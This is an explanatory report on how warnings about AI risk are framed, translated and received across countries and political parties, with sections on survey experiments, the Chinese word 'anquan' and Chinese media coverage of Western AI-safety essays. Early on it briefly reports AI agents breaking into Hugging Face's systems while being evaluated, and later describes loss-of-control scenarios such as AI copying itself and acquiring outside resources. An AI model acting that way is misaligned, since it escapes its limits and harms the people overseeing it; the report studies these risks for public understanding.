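# Communicating AI risk across cultures and political parties, and what nuclear, climate and epidemic messages show

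## What it means for a warning to cross a cultural or political line

Communicating AI risk means telling the public and governments what harm artificial intelligence could do and how they might prevent it. Most people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe have written in English, for readers in the United States and Britain. The companies that build the most capable systems are in the United States and China, which are rivals. If people in only one of these countries believe a warning, developers in the other remain free to carry on. If only one American party believes it, the other can undo that party's rules after the next election.

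Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, said in a Transformer interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement because each wants the others to follow rules. He compared this to managing nuclear risks. The argument works only if both sides think the danger is real. A government that doubts the danger has no reason to give anything up, and one that believes in it but expects its rival not to may fear slowing down alone.

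### The AI safety message

The AI safety message is that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including by escaping human control, and that people should act to prevent it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI by source. Criminals or states may misuse the systems for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. The systems may malfunction, with failures that range from false answers to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. Wide adoption may also harm, for instance, jobs or people's habit of thinking for themselves, even when the systems work properly. Many of these harms are far from catastrophic, and the AI safety message concerns the worst of them.

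In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

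Warnings about AI risk come in weaker and stronger forms. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", next to pandemics and nuclear war. This is an extinction message, meaning that its main point is that AI could kill all or most people, and it doesn't say what anyone should do. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, from October 2025, asks for much more. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, names misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the threats, and asks for licences, liability insurance and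 proof of safety before training. A listener can accept one of these versions and reject another, so "support for AI safety" means little unless we know which version people heard.

### Four ways to fail

A warning can fail because of its words, its frame, its messenger, or the situation in which people hear it. An invented example of a warning is "We need AI safety rules before these systems slip out of our control."

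A warning about AI can fail because of its wording, framing, messenger or timing. A translator uses *anquan*, a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, and a reader in Chengdu takes the warning as a call to keep hackers out. A warehouse worker in Ohio understands every word, but she worries about her wages and sees runaway machines as somebody else's problem. Her brother hears the warning from the head of an AI company and assumes it is advertising. An official in Beijing might have agreed with it in a quiet year, but he hears it a week after Washington tightens its controls on chip exports and concludes that the Americans want to stop China's progress.

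A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as health, security, jobs or duty to children. In the definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, reproduced in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a writer who frames a subject picks out certain parts of it and makes them "more salient" to promote one view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. Bengio used a frame of parental duty when he told the Security Council that a mother in Shanghai and a father in Chicago want the same things from AI for their children. He was arguing against the race frame, in which AI is a contest between nations that one of them will win. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of framing effects in politics, concludes that changing the frame has a real but limited effect.

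The messenger is the person or body that delivers the message. Bengio conceded in his speech that many people suspect a marketing stunt when AI companies describe their own products as dangerous, and he answered by citing independent experts who had confirmed the behaviour. The organisers of the 2025 superintelligence statement sought a broad range of signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute, these included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Susan Rice from Democratic administrations, and former members of Congress from both parties. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* highlighted two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. Such a list offers many kinds of listener a familiar name, but it does not show how many of them changed their minds.

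Political leaders differ from other messengers because they can also give a party cue, a signal to supporters of their side's position. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) tested frames and party cues on voters during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters fell back on their existing party attachments, whichever position the frame or cue favored. Most earlier framing research had used low-profile subjects on which few people held firm views. The Swiss result suggests that a message that works on such a subject may stop working once the parties have taken sides.

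This is one reason salience can both help and hurt a warning. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important (Entman uses "salient" more narrowly, for what stands out within a text). Someone may agree that AI could be catastrophic and still rank it well below rent and hospital waiting times, in which case no politician needs to respond. But an issue that ranks higher also attracts party leaders, who bring party cues with them.

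### Five levels of success

"The message got through" can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Level | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | People grasp what the warning claims | They can restate it correctly |
| Believe | They think it is probably true | Their estimates of the risk change |
| Support | They favour a policy in response | They choose it over alternatives that have a cost |
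| Act | They do something | Votes, donations, protests, changes in how they work |
| Agree | Governments commit themselves jointly | Shared rules, and some means of checking them |

Success at one level is not evidence of success at the next. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. American respondents clearly preferred regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation, but American policy, as the two political scientists describe it, stresses innovation and leaves much to the market. Across the survey, respondents who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. If policymakers resemble that group, a poll of the whole public will overstate how far a warning has reached.

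A warning also does not have to reach these levels in order. Two governments can sign an agreement that few of their citizens have heard of, and people can march for a policy because of a claim they have misunderstood.

### Reading a survey experiment

Most of the measurements at the lower levels come from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, party, temperament and everything else, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the message.

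Suppose 2,000 people read a warning about AI and another 2,000 read an article about gardening. Afterwards, 53% of the first group and 50% of the second support a licensing law. The warning's effect is three percentage points, or three extra supporters per 100 readers. This is a net figure, so for every 100 readers the warning may have won over three and lost none, or won over ten and lost seven.

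A difference between groups could also be due to chance. For groups of equal size *n*, with opinion close to evenly split, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). With 2,000 people per group, the margin is 3.1 points, so a three-point effect could be chance. With 5,000 per group, it falls to two points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the same effect. Ranking two good messages is much harder because they may differ by only half a point, and a margin that small requires about 77,000 people per group.

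Messages also tend to persuade people less in ordinary life than in surveys. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects a 2024 article by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues on American campaigns' own tests of their advertisements, includes a rough conversion. In races below the presidency in 2020, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 1.51 points in the survey but only about 0.015 points in the field, a hundred times less. Survey participants watch the whole advertisement and answer straight away, while voters at home are often distracted. A warning on an unfamiliar subject may do better, because candidates' advertisements also have to overcome existing loyalties. Still, two or three points in a survey is best read as the most a single exposure is likely to achieve. An effect of that size could decide a close referendum if it lasted, but it would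 change very little for a policy that 70% of people already support.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American participants to read seven or eight pages on either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like language. In the human-like version of one passage, nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other version, nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". After exclusions, 718 people remained in these four groups. Across both technologies, the wording made little or no difference on every outcome but one, where the data were inconclusive. This suggests that changing the words while keeping the content does little, at least in one sitting and in English.

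A further 97 participants read unedited articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were inconclusive on loss of control, which is central to the AI safety message. Here Hou and colleagues compared the same people before and after reading, rather than comparing separate groups, so some of the change may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The questions on safety testing also differed between the two rounds, so the shift on society, where the question stayed the same, is the more reliable finding.

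Studies without randomly assigned groups can report more impressive results that are weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. But the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% already called it a global priority before the event began. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered it and nobody raised it.

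### Comparing answers between countries

Asking the same questions in other countries adds difficulties, most obviously translation. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote their questionnaire in English, and professional translators put it into each country's official languages. A good translator avoids plain errors but has a harder time making "regulation" or "safety" sound equally welcome, or equally official, in Hindi, Portuguese and Chinese.

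Some respondents also tend to agree with almost any statement an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness or to finish sooner, and this habit is stronger in some countries than in others. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and China was among the most supportive countries, along with Britain and the United States. They also asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposals, so that respondents couldn't simply agree. Across all seven countries, the proposals that put safety first won by 12 points, but in China the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072). The habit of agreeing could explain the contrast between China's two results. A simpler explanation is that people can want AI regulated and also want the regulation to promote innovation, but the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

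Caution under censorship is even harder to detect. Chinese respondents preferred rules from government authorities to rules from technology firms, and one of the areas the survey covered was AI in policing. Citizens who trust the state would give that answer, but so would citizens who think it unwise to tell a stranger anything else. Researchers can reduce the risk to respondents by giving half the sample a list of harmless statements, giving the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and asking only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of the share who accept the sensitive statement. This method keeps each person's view of that statement private, but its margin of error is much wider than that of a direct question.

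These problems most distort comparisons of levels, such as "70% in one country against 50% in another". They have less effect on the difference between randomly assigned groups inside one country, because a habit of agreeing raises both groups' answers and largely drops out when one is subtracted from the other. This makes it useful to run the same experiment in many countries, as climate researchers have done in 63. But where nearly everyone already agrees, a message has no room to show an effect, and where people fear to answer honestly, their answers may not show a real change of mind.

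### What historical cases can tell

Survey experiments can't test the top level, because researchers can't randomly assign governments to hear a warning. The only evidence at that level is historical, from events that happened once and had no comparison group.

The events of September 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a message got through. Bengio told the Security Council that he was encouraged by that week's statements from the UN Secretary-General and many national leaders, who had called for control of the most advanced AI. The breach at Hugging Face had happened that summer, the UN Scientific Panel had published its findings two days before his speech, and years of warnings had come before both. Some of the leaders may have wanted to restrain foreign technology companies anyway and found the warning useful. Nobody can say which statements would still have been made if one of these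 factors had been absent.

Older cases have the same problem, and the surviving record is also biased. Historians write more about warnings that preceded a treaty than about those that preceded nothing, and the people who gave a successful warning tend to write the memoirs. Historical cases can still provide documents and the order of events. If a leader changed policy before meeting the scientists, the scientists did not cause the change. If the minutes of a private meeting show him repeating their argument to colleagues who opposed it, with no audience to impress, the argument had at least entered the discussion.

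## Translating "AI safety" into Chinese

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In English, safety is freedom from accidental harm, such as a crash caused by worn brakes, while security is protection against an adversary, such as someone who cuts the brake line. *Rengong zhineng anquan*, a translation of "AI safety", therefore also means "AI security".

Most languages use one word for both safety and security, as Spiekermann points out. German has *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Swedish *säkerhet*. English has two words, but Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that people who discuss AI risks sometimes use them interchangeably. Laws and budgets can depend on the difference. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), nuclear safety and nuclear security have developed separate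 legal frameworks and ways of sharing information. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine learning explicitly excludes research on defending the systems against adversaries.

### One sentence, two warnings

A Chinese translation of the invented sentence "Advanced AI creates serious safety risks, and countries should share what they learn about them" renders "safety risks" as *anquan fengxian*.

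A reader who takes the Chinese term to mean "safety" thinks of danger from the system itself, which may pursue a goal nobody intended or fail in a way its developers did not foresee. On this reading, engineers in Hangzhou could learn from an accident in California, and sharing test results is as sensible as sharing reports of plane crashes.

A reader who takes *anquan* to mean "security" rather than "safety" thinks of threats from an enemy, such as foreign hackers, data theft or hostile propaganda. The reader also thinks of national security, *guojia anquan*, which contains the same word. To this reader, sharing test results looks like giving a rival a list of weak points, so even an accurate translation of a call for cooperation can seem like a reason for secrecy.

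Context usually shows which meaning a writer intends, but it often doesn't in writing about AI, because accidents and misuse by criminals and states are both real dangers and an AI safety message can cover both.

The linguistic study *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) compares the English, German and Chinese words. It paraphrases each one in a small vocabulary of simple words that translate easily between languages. The analysis draws on large text collections, including two from universities in Beijing. It distinguishes two senses of *anquan* and also covers the word's use in international relations and public security. The study found that the three words differ in meaning more than many people would expect, and that the differences are related to culture. A translator therefore can't assume that *anquan* always means "safety" or always means "security". Text collections show how people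 use a word, but not how listeners react to a warning. A survey experiment in China could measure that by comparing reactions to a warning that uses *anquan* alone with reactions to one that spells out the danger.

### A proposal to split the word

In May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering proposed that Chinese computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security (Zhao, 2026, *此安全非彼安全*, "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"). *Anbao* already means protective security in diplomacy. China and Peru, for instance, have an *anbao* mechanism to protect Chinese staff and projects. Zhao also considered *anfang*, but that word makes Chinese readers think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

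Most of Zhao's evidence comes from technical standards. Engineers treat safety and security as different problems, and Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings do to the system. Standards bodies have a separate family of documents for each. In Chinese, however, functional safety (keeping the risk from equipment failures tolerable) is *gongneng anquan* and information security is *xinxi anquan*. Translating "safety-security co-assurance", which means checking both properties together while keeping them distinct, repeats *anquan* and obscures the distinction.

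Zhao also gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a safeguard for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car perceives the road. This is a security problem that defeats a safety claim. If the review documents use *anquan* for every problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the makers listed enough dangerous situations, and never ask who could attack the car or request evidence that the update check works.

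The example is hypothetical, and Zhao gives no count of real reviews that went wrong this way. Zhao concedes that Chinese researchers know the difference between the two ideas, but says they have to explain it each time, and that forms, keywords and course titles have no place to record it.

Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection to the new word. *Anquan* is in the names of China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, and in textbooks, university disciplines and national standards. Zhao would therefore leave every official name unchanged and have authors add a note, such as "information *anquan* (here called information *anbao*)". Zhao expects the new word to die out if it doesn't save people trouble.

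Some Chinese researchers are also building a field that combines security and safety. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, treat "security and safety" as one subject, with a single abbreviation, and discuss new disciplines that would join it to AI. Zhao's rules are for technical writing, so popular articles may go on using *anquan* for cybersecurity. Even if every engineer in China adopted *anbao*, newspaper readers would still see *anquan* in warnings about AI.

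### Political content in AI safety standards

Chinese organisations that publish in both languages have to choose whether to translate *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, has "safety" in its English title. But its first principle is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in the text reproduced by SESEC (2025), a European standards project in China. The Chinese has *anquan* in both places. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which was translated as "AI safety and security" in the English version.

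Chinese regulators also use *anquan* to ask for political conformity. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, examined a series of standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025 and brought into force that November. Developers must filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. They must also guard against 31 main *anquan* risks. Some of these match international standards, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One of the main drafting bodies helped write sample questions that are sold as a supplement. In these questions, the democratisation of Taiwan counts as undermining national unity, and advocacy for human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

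Colville concluded that Western researchers had overestimated the level of agreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards in the companies' pledge. But ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the content standards, which Colville considers a fair guide to what the companies meant by *anquan*.

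Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's named some and also praised government programmes. These answers fit the sample questions closely and are good evidence that the companies follow the content rules. But they are weak evidence against Clark and Singer, because a company that censors its chatbot can also fear losing control of it.

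The same body of standards now also covers loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes version 2.0 of the framework, which describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. Because *anquan* officially covers both political censorship and runaway AI, someone who wants to warn a Chinese official about runaway AI would do better to say *shikong* ("loss of control") than to rely on *anquan*.

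### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

English usage has changed too. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, as Zhao recounts, put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission. Zhao leaves both names in English even in the Chinese version of the paper. The usual Chinese translation of both "safety" and "security" is *anquan*, which would have hidden the change of name.

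The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, criticised the change the same day. According to its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the institute would cover only deliberate harms, namely fraud, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse and attacks with biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The group feared that the institute would neglect systems that fail without anyone intending harm, for instance in power grids, in financial markets or on battlefields. It compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

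That was a prediction, made before the renamed institute had done any work, and the Center granted that a new name may change nothing else. It advised American officials not to spend time on the wording, as long as their own institute kept studying both misuse and technical failure. In its view, the name changed because governments increasingly saw AI as a source of national power, and because some people had come to associate "AI safety" with issues such as emotional harm, on which American parties are divided. "Security" avoids that association but fits more easily into a story about rival nations. English speakers can choose between the two words, but *anquan* means both and can carry either association.

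### Glossaries for negotiators

American and Chinese scientists had already run into this problem when discussing nuclear weapons. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control had been meeting for almost 20 years, with interpreters and bilingual members, and still understood some terms differently. In 2006 they decided to write a dictionary together. They exchanged drafts, met twice in Beijing and finished the list in November 2007. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in April 2008 with about 1,000 terms.

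Most of these terms needed only a translation. Where a term had one meaning in one language and several in the other, the teams wrote a common definition. Where people disagreed even within a language, the teams printed the competing definitions, so the entry for "nuclear weapon" includes a NATO definition and a Russian one.

The scientists also separated the two meanings of *anquan*, 18 years before Zhao. In their glossary, nuclear weapon safety, the ability to avoid accidents, is *anquanxing*. Nuclear weapon security, the ability to prevent unauthorised use, is *bao'anxing*, which reverses the two characters of Zhao's *anbao*. But they still used *anquan* for both "security" in the book's title and "safety" in its entry for the Nuclear Safety Convention.

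According to the National Academies, the project led to a glossary of key nuclear terms that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented to the 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is agreement at the highest of the five levels, but only on vocabulary.

This work is at an earlier stage for AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants noticed early on that they couldn't understand each other precisely without shared definitions, according to a Brookings (2025) transcript. They chose to write parallel glossaries, in which each side defines the terms for itself. The Americans published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in August 2024. At a meeting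 in Munich in February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). One participant told China Daily that the purpose was also "understanding why we define things differently".

"Loss of control" shows why this is worth the trouble. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who wrote the Tsinghua CISS entry, found that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control and leave it there. Li proposed a definition, which differs from the American one in important ways:

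| | American experts (Brookings) | Li Qiang (Tsinghua CISS) |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not operate according to the goals humans intended, *or* humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Examples | Misalignment; a capability for deception, self-improvement or self-replication | An AI agent that leaves its set path and causes unpredictable physical effects; terrorists who use AI to learn about nuclear or biological weapons |

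The "or" in Li's version makes it much wider than the American one. A delivery robot that keeps driving to the wrong address fits Li's version even if its owner can switch it off at any time, but it does not fit the American version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class Li's second example as misuse. Two diplomats could sign a promise to prevent loss of control and have different ideas of what they had promised.

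In the American glossary, Brookings defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. This falls far short of the extinction in the Center for AI Safety's statement. A Chinese official who looked up "existential risk" there before reading a message about extinction would underestimate what its writers feared.

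A glossary can reveal such gaps before an agreement is signed, and it can keep two sides from arguing when they mean the same thing. But it helps only people who look words up, and the Chinese edition of the nuclear glossary had a first printing of 2,000 copies. The AI definitions also have no official standing, as the Americans state in their introduction. Even careful bilingual work contains errors. In the English version of Li's entry, developers "will be required to" test regularly for a possible loss of control, but in the Chinese version they test regularly, with no word for "required".

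A good glossary can clarify a disagreement about what governments should do, but it cannot settle one, for example if Beijing wants *anquan* to cover political content and Washington does not. Governments also choose some words for political reasons. The two sides use different names even for the AI talks their leaders agreed to in May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) calls them an "intergovernmental dialogue on AI".

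## How AI warnings are received in China

Chinese technology media translate and summarise many of the English essays that warn about advanced AI, so people in China can follow the argument in Chinese. But what technology readers see is weak evidence of what the general public or officials think.

### Western essays in the technology media

During a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, Calvin Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays. He reported the results in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to stay ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in "Superintelligence Strategy" that states could deter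 each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences, and names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

Duff found six articles on "Superintelligence Strategy", 13 on "Situational Awareness" and more than 20 on each of the other two works, including "AI 2027". Duff sees the increase over time as a sign that the subject is becoming more prominent in China. But "Superintelligence Strategy" and "AI 2027" came out within a month of each other in 2025, so the difference between them must have another cause. Some of the attention to "Situational Awareness" also came a year after it was published, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made news.

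The best summaries came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers each. AI Era covered Amodei's essay the day after he published it and called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American controls on chip exports to China. State-affiliated organisations took little part in the discussion. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

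Of the 61 sources, 85% were neutral about the essay. Duff describes the response as serious and sympathetic, but the figure is better evidence that it was serious than that it was sympathetic, because a journalist who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it, think it absurd or have no view. Some readers were alarmed. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car who are discussing dinner while the front is already over a cliff.

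Chinese editors were much less willing to pass on what the essays said about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, and most of those did so in passing, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for "The Adolescence of Technology", probably because the race is the plot of "AI 2027", while Amodei's passages on China are part of a list of risks and editors can cut them without an obvious omission.

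Some of the cuts were small. One translation of Amodei's essay replaced the Chinese Communist Party's name with "large state entities", and another outlet wrote about the misuse of AI to seize power without saying who might seize it. AI Era printed a timeline of "AI 2027" with every event involving China removed. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial publisher, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay, including his general discussion of authoritarian misuse, but left out the paragraph that singled out the party.

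Duff thinks writers and editors made these choices themselves. The original essays are freely accessible in mainland China, and a few sources openly discussed the passages on China, which would be odd if the state had ordered their removal. Self-censorship is one likely motive. Another is that technology readers care more about what AI will soon be able to do than about geopolitics, which could also explain why an essay on deterrence between states got so little coverage. Both motives would lead to the same cuts, so it's impossible to tell from the articles alone how much each contributed.

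The editing removed much of the framing of AI as a race but kept most of the safety message. A Chinese reader of the edited version of Amodei's essay may therefore be less hostile to its argument about loss of control than someone who reads in the original that China's government is a danger to the world. But the edited version doesn't explain why Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Duff suggests that Western participants in talks can now assume that technically literate Chinese counterparts know the basic arguments. Some of those counterparts may, however, have read a different version of them.

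Readership was large for such long and technical essays. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and Duff estimates a total of more than a million readers each for "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology". A million people is less than 0.1% of China's population, and a view means only that someone opened a page. Nobody asked these readers what they believed before and afterwards, so the study is evidence that they could have understood the warning, not that it persuaded them. Duff's stronger argument is that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring ideas from them into regulation. A few thousand such readers could therefore matter more than a million others. Duff hopes that Chinese developers will at least know about the danger if they build advanced systems, but the study did not test that.

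### What students and the wider public think

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% did not.

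American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the low ranking is not unique to China. The ranking also depends on what AI is compared with. When Corvino and Li asked which of AI's risks was most concerning, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

When the same students were asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7% disagreed and 26% agreed. This is consistent with a low fear of extinction, because AI can be unsafe without wiping out humanity. The share who think cooperation is necessary may be lower than 60.7%, because someone who expects AI to be unsafe whatever governments do would also have disagreed.

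The students' answer on cooperation is also the one the Chinese government would prefer. The survey was anonymous, but the students had given their WeChat identities to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that caution may have affected the answers on cooperation and regulation. Regulation had the support of 85.3%. Only 35% supported a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it, while about 60% of Americans had supported a similar pause in a 2023 YouGov poll. A campaigner would have found it easier to win these students' support for regulation than for a pause. However, elite students are a narrow group, and they answered before the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 changed the place of AI in Chinese public life.

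Surveys of the wider population show optimism about AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, according to Vivian Wang of the New York Times, quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Wang suggested that the difference may come from how companies have deployed AI in each country and how government and industry leaders have talked about it.

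### Optimism and the fear of being left behind

Zilan Qian, writing in the magazine Asterisk, argues instead that part of what looks like enthusiasm is fear. Qian traces this fear to the 1990s, when China exposed its state enterprises to the market under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Their work units had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, so they lost more than wages. In the same decade, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold.

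People saw their neighbours become rich or poor almost overnight, and many concluded that those who had failed were lazy or slow to adapt. Officials encouraged this view by presenting each change as inevitable and telling citizens to seize the opportunity. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. In Qian's account, the last bus was learning English around 2000 and coding in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their devices.

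The queues formed despite several official warnings about OpenClaw's security risks. Few messengers in China, if any, are more powerful than the state, and its warnings were specific and concerned a product that people could decline to install. If Qian is right, many of the people queuing heard the warnings and judged being left behind to be the greater risk. A foreign scientist who asks the same people to support slower development is asking them to accept that risk.

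Qian also argues that the usual survey questions can't separate optimism about AI from anxiety. Someone who says that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may be excited about it, or may only think that it is too important to miss, as many people thought about English. Qian doesn't claim that the optimism is false, since many Chinese people have seen technology improve their lives within a generation.

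Other surveys support the claim that acceptance and fear coexist. Qian cites figures of 95% willing to accept AI and 49% who believe it will replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% hold both views. In a 2025 survey by a Beijing business school, cited in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), 85.5% of some 11,800 professionals said they might lose their work to AI within three years. Fortune (2026) reports that worries about jobs, whatever their cause, are making Chinese consumers reluctant to spend. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* finds growing "AI anxiety" in Chinese internet searches.

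It is harder to show that fear causes the optimism. S&P Global (2026) asked internet users in both countries whether they were afraid that AI could someday eliminate their job, and the answers were almost the same:

| Question | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% | 35% | New Savanna, from KPMG |
| Is AI more beneficial than harmful? | over 85% | under 45% | Asterisk, from Stanford's AI Index |
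| Are you afraid AI could eliminate your job? | 47% | 45% | S&P Global |

A difference of two points in fear can't by itself produce a difference of 34 points or more in optimism. Qian's argument also depends on Chinese and American workers responding differently to the same fear. The United States has its own Rust Belt, and a Chinese scholar quoted by Qian compares Tiexi to it. Qian explains the different responses by saying that Americans who want to regulate or stop AI believe the change can still be steered, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s had no such choice.

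That is plausible, but these surveys don't test it. A better test would compare families who went through the layoffs with families who prospered in the south, to see whether the first group adopts AI more anxiously. Even that comparison might show little difference if, as Qian believes, the mentality has since spread to every class and region. Wang's explanation also fits the national figures. The Human Rights Foundation warns, in HRF (2026), against mistaking a lack of visible opposition for consensus in a country that has silenced independent journalists and labour advocates.

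### From the stop button to Xi's speech

In 2021, two years before the Western statements on extinction risk, an advisory body of China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the body. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces concern among Chinese technical experts back to the late 2010s. Policymakers' immediate priority was to prevent AI from producing politically unacceptable content.

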